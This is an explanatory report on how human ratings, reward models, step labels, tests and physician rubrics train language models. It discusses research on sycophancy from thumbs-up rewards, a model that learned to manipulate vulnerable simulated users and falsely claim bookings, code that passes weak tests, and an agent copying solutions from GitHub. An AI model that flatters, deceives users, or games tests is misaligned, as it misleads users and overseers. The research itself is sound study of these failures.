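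OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. One update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers these clicks useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

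An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.5 points above a flattering one, while the signal from users' clicks puts the flattering answer 2 points ahead. If clicks get a weight of w and the primary signal gets the rest, the honest answer leads by

0.5(1 − w) − 2w = 0.5 − 2.5w

With a 10% weight on clicks, the honest answer still scores 0.25 points higher than the flattering one, but raising the weight to 30% puts the flattering answer ahead by the same amount. OpenAI did not disclose its actual weights or how much each change contributed.

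OpenAI's checks before release mostly looked good. The company had no test for sycophancy, and its expert testers did not name it as a problem, though some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. A small group of users who tried the update liked it. The company trusted the users over the testers, and later called this the wrong decision.

That trial was very unlikely to expose the fault because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage, which partly measured the same approval the model had just learned to get.

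OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, even when user trials go well. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction but did not commit to dropping users' clicks as a reward.

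### What users reward

In a similar experiment, published by Meta as *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would react to a message with a heart ("Love"). Only about 0.1% of messages received one. Users often gave hearts to end a conversation warmly, and many hearts came from chats about personal writing or from people bonding with the chatbot.

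The researchers trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three had the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3), which came from reward models trained on paid annotators' judgements. Only the weight on hearts differed. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users:

| Weight on hearts | Change in the rate of Love reactions |
|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline |
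| 0.1 | +9.7% |
| 0.3 | +28% |

Helpfulness and safety scores fell in both versions trained on hearts, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight. The model's tone became bubblier. When the researchers optimised too strongly for hearts, it repeated closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users seldom give hearts to refusals, so the reward model sometimes penalised appropriate refusals. Filtering its training data barely helped, and the researchers relied on the safety reward to compensate.

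A company that looked only at how often users gave hearts would have chosen the version with the largest drop in helpfulness. Hearts do have some value, since new users who gave them more often were also more likely to still be using the chatbot a week later. But returning to a chatbot is not evidence that its answers were right.

A chatbot may also have much more information about a user who rates it than about a paid rater. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama 3 model on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model received notes about each user's character, and some users rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour, such as taking drugs. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to encourage them while giving the others appropriate advice. A model in training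 usually has no information about which paid rater will judge its answer, so it can exploit weaknesses that raters share but not the quirks of one person.

Williams and colleagues tried using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which helped in some settings. In one setting, the chatbot had been falsely telling users that it had booked their tickets, and with the filter it learned to talk them out of booking instead. Standard tests for sycophancy often showed little change in the trained models. Language models played the users throughout, so the experiment shows what a chatbot can learn from such rewards, but not how many real people would give them.

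More recent models also agree more when they are given personal information about the user. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), Meta researchers tested 14 models with messages written to invite unwarranted agreement. The models agreed inappropriately about 7 percentage points more often when a profile of an invented user came directly before the message.

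### Agreement in paid raters' choices

Evidence that paid raters also favour agreement comes largely from Anthropic's helpfulness data, in which raters compared pairs of answers to their own messages. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) took 15,000 of these comparisons and had GPT-4 describe how the two answers differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and assertiveness. They fitted a statistical model to predict the rater's choice from those differences. It was right on 71.3% of the comparisons not used to fit it, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

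Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, though not always the best. With other features held equal, no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters favoured truthful answers as well as ones that agreed with the user.

Agreement is often the right response, because users are often right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore had an AI grader judge both how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. They applied it to three datasets:

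| Dataset | Who chose | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Paid crowd workers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

The preference for agreement was modest, and often strongest where agreement was appropriate. In Anthropic's data, the gap was 14.5 points for valid factual claims and 3.4 for invalid claims about morality or relationships. Among Arena's visitors, the gap was larger for the invalid claims, at 23.4 points compared with 14.2 for the valid factual ones. Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answer to invalid claims about morality or relationships.

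When more was at stake, the gap widened from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Arena's data but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 points in Anthropic's. This fits the idea that paid raters take more care than users, but payment alone does not explain the pattern. The datasets also differ in their questions and instructions, and Anthropic's paid raters had the largest gap overall.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters are more likely to reward sycophancy when they wrote the prompt themselves, because someone who asks a question based on a mistaken belief will tend to prefer the answer that confirms it. They conjecture that having different people write the prompts and rate the answers would reduce sycophancy, but did not test this. InstructGPT's raters already mostly ranked answers to prompts written by customers.

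Separating the roles would not help a rater who cannot tell which answer is right. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and, for each one, showed crowd workers two replies to a user who believed it. One reply corrected the user and explained why, and the other agreed persuasively. Five people judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. On the hardest ones, the reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time. The researchers had used another reward model to pick each of those sycophantic replies from 4,096 attempts, which made them unusually convincing.

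The assistants that Sharma's team tested are now outdated. One of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged its answer. But people may well still struggle with persuasive misconceptions, as they did then.

### Confidence mistaken for accuracy

Raters also trust answers that sound confident. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), the researchers gave models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or with authority. One group of crowd workers scored each answer's overall quality, and another marked specific faults, including factual errors. The researchers checked 300 examples of each kind of fault themselves.

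Crowd workers missed some factual errors in every kind of answer, and missed more in assertive ones. They reported more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer errors in the cautious ones. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores, although this may be because good answers sound more assertive. Factual errors lowered those scores much less than refusing to answer did.

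Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than a model from Cohere when their answers had similar quality scores. They say the evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness is preliminary because the two models differed in many other ways. Instructions to raters can also make a model less assertive. When OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to reward uncertainty, the model began to hedge too much.

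### Programmers who preferred wrong answers

People can check code by running it. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT on 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other. The researchers compared its answers with the accepted human ones and with documentation. They found that 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained incorrect information and 77% were needlessly wordy.

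Twelve people with programming experience, mostly students, then compared pairs of answers to questions from a set of eight. They were not told which answer came from ChatGPT. They could run code and search the web, but not consult Stack Overflow or ChatGPT. They averaged five questions in 20 minutes, or about two minutes per answer.

Participants preferred the human answer 65% of the time and ChatGPT's 35%. They overlooked the errors in incorrect answers 39% of the time. About 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong, compared with five of the eight ChatGPT answers overall, so in this small sample a preference for ChatGPT's answer did not indicate that it was correct.

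Seven participants said that logical explanations and thorough, readable solutions led them to believe wrong answers. Others liked ChatGPT's polite, textbook-like style. Familiarity with the topic made no significant difference to whether participants noticed errors.

The answers came from the free version of ChatGPT in 2023, which used GPT-3.5, so the 52% error rate is also out of date. The 2026 study of Python programmers showed that plausible mistakes in code are still difficult to recognise.

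### How visible features enter the reward

Length, tone and agreement are visible at a glance, while checking correctness can take minutes or hours. A rater who runs out of time still has to choose, and may go by those visible features. The reward model then learns to score responses by them.

Suppose every pair contains one correct answer and one wrong one, and the longer answer is correct half the time. Raters check some pairs and pick the correct answer. On the rest, they pick the longer one. A further 10% of all choices are random. When the correct answer is also the longer one, it wins 95% of the time however often raters check. The results for the other pairs depend on checking, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives the number of points each feature adds to the reward:

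| Pairs that raters check | Short correct answer beats long wrong one | Reward for being correct | Reward for being longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 77% | 2.08 | 0.87 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.47 | 1.47 |
| 20% | 23% | 0.87 | 2.08 |

If raters check only one pair of answers in five, the policy gains more reward by writing longer answers than by writing correct ones. Real reward models may favour length even more, because length is easy to measure while correctness has to be inferred.

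Coding models often write overly defensive code, which checks for errors that cannot occur or handles them at needless length. Lopopolo, a software engineer, says in *Aligned to whom?* (2026) that they do this because "a non-expert rewarded the model" for it during training. This is plausible, since extra checks look careful and a reader has to know the rest of the program to see that they are unnecessary. But it is a conjecture without data, and automatic tests that fail any program that crashes could encourage the same habit without a rater. An experiment could test the explanation by having experts and novices compare programs that differ only in these checks.

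Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of controlled comparison on ordinary text in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers compared the majority choice with the preferences of four public reward models.

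The reward models contradicted the majority on 39.4% of pairs, and on more than half of those that tested jargon or vagueness. The exaggerated features had a weak negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12) but a clear positive one with the reward models' choices (+0.36). In a sample of the reward models' training data, when two answers differed in how much jargon they used, the one with more was chosen 54.4% of the time. Small imbalances like this may have taught the reward models to treat a feature as a sign of quality. However, people liked lists almost as much as the reward models did.

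### Removing the bias from the reward

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models by training them on additional pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature was labelled as worse. The share of pairs on which the models' choices differed from people's fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average difference between how often people and the models chose the exaggerated answer fell from 20.5 to 10 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, held steady. Some bias remained, and the method requires developers to know which features to exaggerate.

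A strict length limit is simpler, and it worked for the critiques in Google DeepMind's debate experiment. It suits critiques better than answers, because some questions need long answers.

Developers can also ask raters to score correctness separately from style, as Nvidia did. This directs raters' attention to errors but does not give them the time or knowledge to find them. Hosking's results show that raters can misjudge correctness even when they score it separately. The crowd workers who missed errors in assertive answers had a separate question about factual accuracy, and none about overall quality. In another test, the researchers showed raters answers that belonged to a different prompt. These answers were no less factual than usual, but raters marked them down for factual errors as well as for irrelevance.

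For agreement, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making such agreement more common than it was in the starting model. In the notation used earlier, where β sets the strength of the drift penalty, it is

λ = β ln(average of exp(r/β) over agreeing answers / average of exp(r/β) over correcting answers)

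or zero if this is negative. Suppose the starting model agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time, and the first average is twice the second. Ordinary training would raise the rate to 33%. With β at 0.05, a penalty of about 0.035 points would keep it at 20%.

Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with this penalty, but they cite earlier experiments in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. Applying the penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement, including implied agreement. It also requires knowing that the user is wrong, so the problem of checking the facts remains.

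AI judges show these biases too. When Bharadwaj and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges, the models preferred the more flattering answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The judge's instructions also matter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with AI judges whose grading criteria either emphasised or played down values chosen as likely to favour sycophancy, such as empathy and social harmony. Emphasising these values raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points compared with playing them down.

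## Mathematics labelled one step at a time

OpenAI tried to make it easier for raters to tell whether an answer is right by dividing the answer into parts. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues asked raters to check solutions to mathematics problems one line at a time, and they released the resulting 800,000 labels as a dataset called PRM800K. Researchers call checking each step process supervision, as opposed to outcome supervision, which uses only the final answer.

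### Marking a solution line by line

The problems came from MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition questions for secondary-school students. A language model wrote solutions with one step per line. Raters marked a line positive if it was correct and reasonable, and negative if it was not. They marked it neutral if it was hard to classify, for example if it was true but made no progress.

For most of the dataset, raters stopped at the first line they labelled negative, because it is often unclear how to label the lines after an error. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a solution that finds x = 2 when the correct value is 3. The algebra that follows may be valid, but it uses the wrong number.

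In one published record, a rater labelled a solution for the greatest common factor of 20! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20) and 200,000. The rater marked two lines of planning neutral. The third line gave 200,000 as 2⁵ × 10⁴, which is actually 320,000. The rater marked it negative and did not have to judge the other 13 lines. Labelling took about four and a half minutes, including four alternative versions of the faulty line. The final answer of 320,000 was easier to judge than the steps, since no factor of 200,000 can be larger than 200,000, but the step label also located the mistake.

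Raters could flag a line they did not know how to label, or give up on a problem. Every candidate first labelled the same 30 questions, and OpenAI kept the candidates who agreed with its own labels more than 75% of the time. It also mixed solutions it had already labelled into each later round, to check that raters still agreed with its labels.

The 75% threshold was the minimum for passing a screening test, and most candidates who passed presumably did better. It does not measure the error rate of the finished dataset, although *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) infers from it that up to a quarter of the final labels may be wrong.

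### Why raters saw convincing wrong answers

The labels cover about 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. OpenAI used an answer key to identify solutions that ended in a wrong answer, and favoured those that its current reward model scored highest. Like the code with planted bugs in the CriticGPT study, each of these solutions was certain to contain at least one error, in this case one that the reward model had missed.

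The researchers retrained the reward model several times and used each new version to choose the next solutions to label. In a smaller experiment, they estimated that this selection made each label about 2.6 times as useful as random selection did. Some solutions in the dataset were still unconvincing, including the one about 20!, which the reward model had given a score of only 0.01.

### From step labels to one score

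The reward model reads a solution and estimates, at the end of each line, the probability p that the line is correct. Training penalises it by −ln p on a line that raters accepted and by −ln(1 − p) on a line they rejected. The score for the whole solution is the product of these probabilities:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The product of the probabilities for each line is an estimate of the chance that every line is correct. Lightman and colleagues counted neutral lines as acceptable when scoring, and found that using the lowest probability instead of the product made little difference.

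Suppose a bag holds three red and three blue marbles, and someone draws two without putting the first one back. What is the chance that the second is red? The correct answer is 1/2, and this invented solution reaches it:

| Line | Rater's label | Reward model's p |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Three of the six marbles are red. | Positive | 0.98 |
| 2. The first draw does not change what is in the bag. | Negative | 0.10 |
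| 3. So three of six marbles are red at the second draw. | None | 0.60 |
| 4. The chance is 3/6, or 1/2. | None | 0.95 |

The flawed solution scores 0.06, while a sound one with probabilities of 0.98, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.97 would score 0.81. Both would pass a check of the final answer. But a model that reasons the flawed way will get a slightly different question wrong. If it is asked for the chance that both marbles are red, it will answer 1/4 instead of the correct 1/5.

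### What the 78% result compared

To compare the two kinds of supervision, Lightman and colleagues had a model based on GPT-4 write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems that they had kept out of training. Three methods then picked a solution or answer for each problem:

| Method | Problems answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Reward model trained on step labels | 78.2% |
| Reward model trained on final answers | 72.4% |
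| Majority vote (the most common final answer) | 69.6% |

All three methods chose from the same solutions, and both reward models started from the same pretrained model. OpenAI did not train a policy on either reward model, so the result applies to choosing between existing solutions.

The final-answer model learned from 100 random solutions per problem, while the step-level model learned mostly from convincing wrong ones, so part of the gap between them could come from the choice of solutions rather than the labels. To test this, the researchers trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, using their large step-level model in place of human raters. Training on step labels still worked better than training on final answers or on the large model's verdict on each whole solution. Knowing where an error lies therefore helps, at least when the labeller is consistent.

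The test also graded solutions only by their final answers, so the one about marbles would have passed. The results show that step labels help to find correct answers, but not how often the reasoning behind those answers was sound.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind had directly measured errors in models' reasoning on grade-school problems. Training on final answers produced nearly as many right answers as training on worked solutions. But among right answers, the best model trained only on final answers made a reasoning mistake 12.4% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a model trained on worked solutions and step labels.

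The difficulty of the problems may explain why step labels improved the answers in OpenAI's experiment much more than in DeepMind's. Zheng and colleagues had experts check solutions by 12 open models and counted how many with a right answer contained a faulty step:

| Problem set | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 3.5% |
| MATH (competition) | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% |
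| Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | 51.8% |

A right answer is good evidence of sound reasoning on easy problems but poor evidence on hard ones. This pattern held for all the models tested, though they are now old and newer ones will make fewer mistakes on the same questions.

### Whether a step is easier to judge than the whole

Process supervision assumes that people can judge a single line more reliably than a complete answer. This is plausible for arithmetic, but DeepMind's raters disagreed even about grade-school problems for which they had a reference solution. For the model with the 12.4% rate, at least one of two raters found a mistake in 22.8% of answers, but both did in only 2.1%.

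Small errors on single lines also add up. If a rater wrongly rejects 2% of correct lines, and these errors are independent, they will reject a flawless ten-line solution 18% of the time and a flawless 50-line proof 64% of the time. Dividing a long answer into lines therefore helps only if judging a line is much easier than judging the whole answer.

Some errors concern the overall approach. ProcessBench's experts had doctoral-level training in mathematics and only had to find the first faulty step, but they hesitated when they were unsure how to solve the problem, which made them slower and less accurate. Zheng and colleagues then gave them reference solutions, but still discarded about 30% of the solutions being labelled, mostly because no three of the five experts could agree. Among the flawed solutions that were kept, the first three experts agreed on where the error was 67% of the time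 for grade-school problems and 48% for Omni-MATH.

An omission is hard to mark because there may be no faulty line to label. Suppose a solution starts from the equation √(x + 6) = x. Squaring both sides gives x + 6 = x², so x must be 3 or −2. Each line follows from the one before, but −2 does not satisfy the original equation, because √4 is 2, not −2. The solution needed another line to check both values. A rater who asks only whether each line follows will accept everything up to the conclusion, and may also accept a conclusion that lists both values as solutions.

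Raters can catch omissions if they are told to look for them, but this makes the work slow. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians labelled 1,860 steps in 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had written to recent olympiad-style problems. They marked a step wrong if it relied on something the solution had not justified. The project took more than 500 hours, including reviews, or about two and a half hours per solution. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout.

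Programs can also have errors in how their parts connect, and a large program has far more connections than a short proof has lines. For example, one function may return a time in seconds while another expects milliseconds. Each function is correct by its own description, so a rater can find the error only by reading them together.

*SWE-Shepherd* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with a reward model that scored the individual actions of a coding agent. The average score was 0.489 on tasks the agent solved and 0.482 on tasks it did not. Scoring each action separately clearly did little to identify programs that worked, and the paper warns that such rewards can favour "locally consistent but incomplete solutions". The scores came from heuristics, however, so they are weak evidence of what skilled raters would have done.

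### Labels from sampled continuations

The cost of human labels led researchers to generate labels automatically. In Math-Shepherd, a program cuts a solution off after a step, and a language model completes it several times. If any completion reaches the known answer, the step counts as correct. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes a faster method, which tests the middle of the solution first and then searches the half that contains the first error in the same way. With eight completions per test, a 16-step solution needs about 32 completions instead of 128.

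This procedure measures whether a step can still lead to the right answer, not whether the step is true. It would approve the false second line about the marbles, since a model that continues from there will easily arrive at 1/2. Newer models make the problem worse because they often correct their own errors. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) points out that a wrong step then looks right, because the completions recover from it.

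Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared the sources of labels by training reward models of the same size on each. They tested how well the models located errors on ProcessBench, with a score out of 100 that combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions. They also had each model choose the best of eight solutions to problems from seven benchmarks:

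| Source of labels | Training examples | Locating errors | Right answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| AI judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

The reward model trained on human labels was clearly the best at finding mistakes, even with less than a third of the data. It had no advantage in choosing answers, and none of the three reward models beat a majority vote, which scored 66.2%. OpenAI's step-level model had comfortably beaten majority voting, but it was much larger and had 1,860 solutions to choose from. A developer who looked only at final answers would have seen no reason to pay for human labels.

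### DeepSeek's objections and the return to checking proofs

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried step-level rewards while developing its reasoning model R1 and abandoned them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives three reasons. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Judging whether a step is correct is also hard, since automatic labels may be unsatisfactory and human labelling does not scale. A policy trained against a step-level reward model learns to exploit it, and retraining the reward model takes additional resources. DeepSeek still found step-level reward models good at ranking finished solutions, which is how OpenAI had tested its own.

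R1 answered 97.3% of OpenAI's 500 held-out MATH problems correctly. An earlier version, which DeepSeek trained only with automatic rewards, mainly for correct final answers, scored 95.9%. These results aren't fairly comparable with the 78.2%, because R1 started from a newer pretrained model, but they show that a developer can reach high accuracy on such problems without step labels.

Proofs often have no final answer to compare with a key, so the reasoning itself has to be checked. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), DeepSeek trained a model to find faults in proofs written in ordinary language, and added a second check on whether the reported faults were real. It then used more computing power for verification to label harder proofs without human raters. The system reached gold-medal level on problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

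Published projects now use people mostly to supply reference labels for AI checkers. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) uses an automatic proof checker trained on a large set of expert annotations. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), language models label the steps of data analyses, while experts verify the explanations of common errors and compare the AI labels with their own before the process runs at scale. Hard2Verify uses its labels to test checkers. On its first-error task, a 72-billion-parameter step-level reward model scored 37.3, compared with 78.3 on ProcessBench. The weaker checkers accepted nearly every step.

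The leading companies keep their training methods secret, so it is not known how many human step labels they still buy. Research mathematics still needs expert judgement. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested an AI agent that checks proofs one step at a time, using 21 proofs that experts had already classified as valid or invalid. The paper warns that on unfamiliar mathematics, language models "can be easily deceived by formal-sounding pseudoproofs".

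## Tests and expert rubrics in place of a rater's verdict

A computer can check an answer by running the program or comparing the result with a known solution, so formal-sounding language does not help a wrong answer pass. Developers now rely on these automatic checks for much of the training of models that write code and do mathematics. People still contribute earlier in the process, by writing the tests that a program must pass or, where no test is possible, a rubric, which is a list of criteria for grading an answer.

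### How passing tests becomes a reward

*DeepSeek-R1* describes training a model on questions whose answers a program could check: mathematics and programming problems, multiple-choice science questions, and logic puzzles. The first version of the model, R1-Zero, made 16 attempts at each question. In mathematics, an attempt earned 1 point if its final answer matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. For competition programming, DeepSeek ran each attempt against hidden tests, inputs and expected outputs that the model was never given. A second reward, with equal weight, went to attempts that put the reasoning and the answer between the required markers.

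The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compares the attempts at the same question:

advantage = (reward for this attempt − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. If 8 of 16 programs pass and each earns 1 point, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so a passing program gets an advantage of +1 and a failing one gets −1. If only one program passes, it gets +3.87 and the others get −0.26 each, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 pass or all fail, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question.

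Grading all of R1-Zero's training answers by hand would have been impractical. Training ran for 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each, or about 5.3 million answers. A rater who spent two minutes on each answer would need about 177,000 hours, or nearly 90 years of full-time work. During training, the model's accuracy on a 2024 competition for American high-school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

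The tests depended on human work. For part of its coding data, DeepSeek collected 7,655 problems from Codeforces and AtCoder, two programming-competition sites that do not publish their original tests. It had an earlier model write programs that generate test inputs, including inputs large enough to make a slow solution run out of time. It then filtered the tests using solutions that people had submitted to these problems. It discarded any test that a correct submission failed, and from the rest it selected tests that exposed faults in incorrect submissions.

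DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of this training because their correctness was difficult to determine. R1-Zero's answers were also hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English, which neither reward penalized. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, even though a trial on a smaller model showed that this reward slightly lowered coding performance.

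For open-ended requests, DeepSeek still needed a reward model. It trained one on 66,000 comparisons in which another of its models, DeepSeek-V3, had picked the more helpful answer. Training against this reward model for too long led to overoptimisation. In one run, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning.

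### A program that passes every test

An automatic check is only as good as the cases it covers. Suppose the task is to write a function that splits a restaurant bill, in cents, equally among a group of people. A model writes:

```python
def split(total, people):
    return [total // people] * people
```

The `//` sign divides and discards any remainder. The function passes all three tests:

| Bill in cents | People | Expected result | Function's result |
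|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 3 | 300, 300, 300 | 300, 300, 300 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 250, 250, 250, 250 | 250, 250, 250, 250 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 500 |

But if three people split a bill of 1,000 cents, the function charges each 333. That adds up to 999, and the restaurant is a cent short. None of the tests involves a remainder, so none catches this.

Suppose that in a group of 16 attempts, three programs are correct, five lose the cent and eight crash. The eight that don't crash all pass, so the five wrong ones get the same advantage of +1 as the three correct ones. Adding one test with a remainder would raise the correct programs' advantage to +2.08 and lower that of the five wrong ones to −0.48. The reward in Wen's experiment used only the two simplest tests for each problem, which left many such gaps.

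The new test needs care too, because someone has to pay the extra cent. A test that accepts only 334, 333 and 333 will reject a program that returns 333, 333 and 334, which is just as fair. A better test would check that the shares add up to the bill and that no two differ by more than a cent. But if the restaurant wants the person who booked the table to pay the extra cent, this looser test will also accept programs that charge it to someone else.

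Formal proof checking is the strictest kind of automatic check. Lean is a language for writing mathematics that a computer can verify, and its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. A developer can reward a policy for such a proof without asking anyone to judge the argument, but someone still has to judge whether the formal statement matches the intended claim. Suppose a bank wants a proof that withdrawals never take an account below zero, and an engineer represents the balance as a natural number. When Lean subtracts natural numbers, it stops at zero, so 2 − 5 equals 0. The theorem is then true however much a customer withdraws, so a valid proof gives the bank no protection against overdrafts.

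### When people read the code that passed

Competition problems come with precise descriptions, but work on real software has to meet standards that nobody has written as tests. R1 did better than 96.3% of human participants on Codeforces, up from 58.7% for DeepSeek-V3. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from public software projects, R1 scored 49.2% and V3 scored 42.0%. DeepSeek attributes the smaller gain on engineering tasks to a shortage of training data for them.

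Even a good score on such problems can overstate how useful the code is. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared test results with human judgement on 18 tasks from two large software projects. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gave the tasks to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. About 38% of the agent's attempts passed the tests that the projects' own developers had written, with a 95% margin of error of 19 points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 attempts by hand and judged that none was ready to merge, or add to the project:

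| Problem found in review | 11 attempts that failed the tests | 4 attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar faults | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

In one of the four passing attempts, the main function was wrong but passed every test, as the bill-splitting function did. The tests did not cover the other problems, which were about as common in attempts that passed as in those that failed. METR roughly estimated that the passing attempts needed another 26 minutes of human work on average, compared with the 1.3 hours the original developers typically spent on a task.

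METR's staff made these judgements themselves, on a small sample. In a larger follow-up, *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed pull requests (PRs), which are proposed code changes, for three projects in SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers decide which changes go into a project. The four reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, without being told who or what had written them. Of these changes, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human developers that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them.

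The researchers used that 68% to adjust for the maintainers' strictness, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. They rejected some changes for style and others because they did not solve the problem or broke another part of the project. The tests rarely failed valid changes. When maintainers looked at changes that had failed, they found a valid one for only 1 of 27 problems.

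The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as strict with good AI-written code as with good human code. The models also had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. The researchers expect that better prompting would fix many of the quality problems. Maintainers would also be an imperfect replacement for the tests, because they turned down almost a third of the changes that their own projects had accepted. A reward based on a single maintainer's verdict would therefore bring back the disagreement found among other raters.

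The newest model in that study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tests six much newer models on tasks from the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two in the title, which lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

An agent can also pass tests without solving the problem. METR did not show its agent the tests, so the agent could not write code that just returned the expected outputs. But the projects were public, and in several attempts the agent found the human developer's solution on GitHub. METR excluded these attempts, then checked the agent's other attempts at the same tasks and found a few more copied solutions. A programmer might reasonably look for an existing fix, but in training a copied solution would earn full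 reward, and the model would learn to look for answers instead of working them out.

### Rubrics written by physicians

METR suggests that the gap between test results and human judgement will matter less if AI models can reliably judge the qualities that tests do not measure. Most attempts to have models do this use rubrics. A well-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to assess chatbots' answers in medical conversations.

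For HealthBench, 262 physicians wrote criteria for 5,000 conversations. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things that an answer should not do. A language model, GPT-4.1, reads the conversation and the answer and decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The score is

score = points for all criteria met / total of the positive points available

In an invented example that works the same way, a user writes that her father's speech is suddenly slurred and he can't lift his right arm, and asks whether he should lie down. These are signs of a stroke. The chatbot replies, "This could be a stroke. Call an ambulance now, and give him an aspirin while you wait."

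| Criterion | Points | Met? | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call emergency services immediately | +10 | Yes | 10 |
| Tells the user to note when the symptoms began | +6 | No | 0 |
| Identifies a stroke as a likely cause | +4 | Yes | 4 |
| Suggests waiting to see whether the symptoms pass | −8 | No | 0 |

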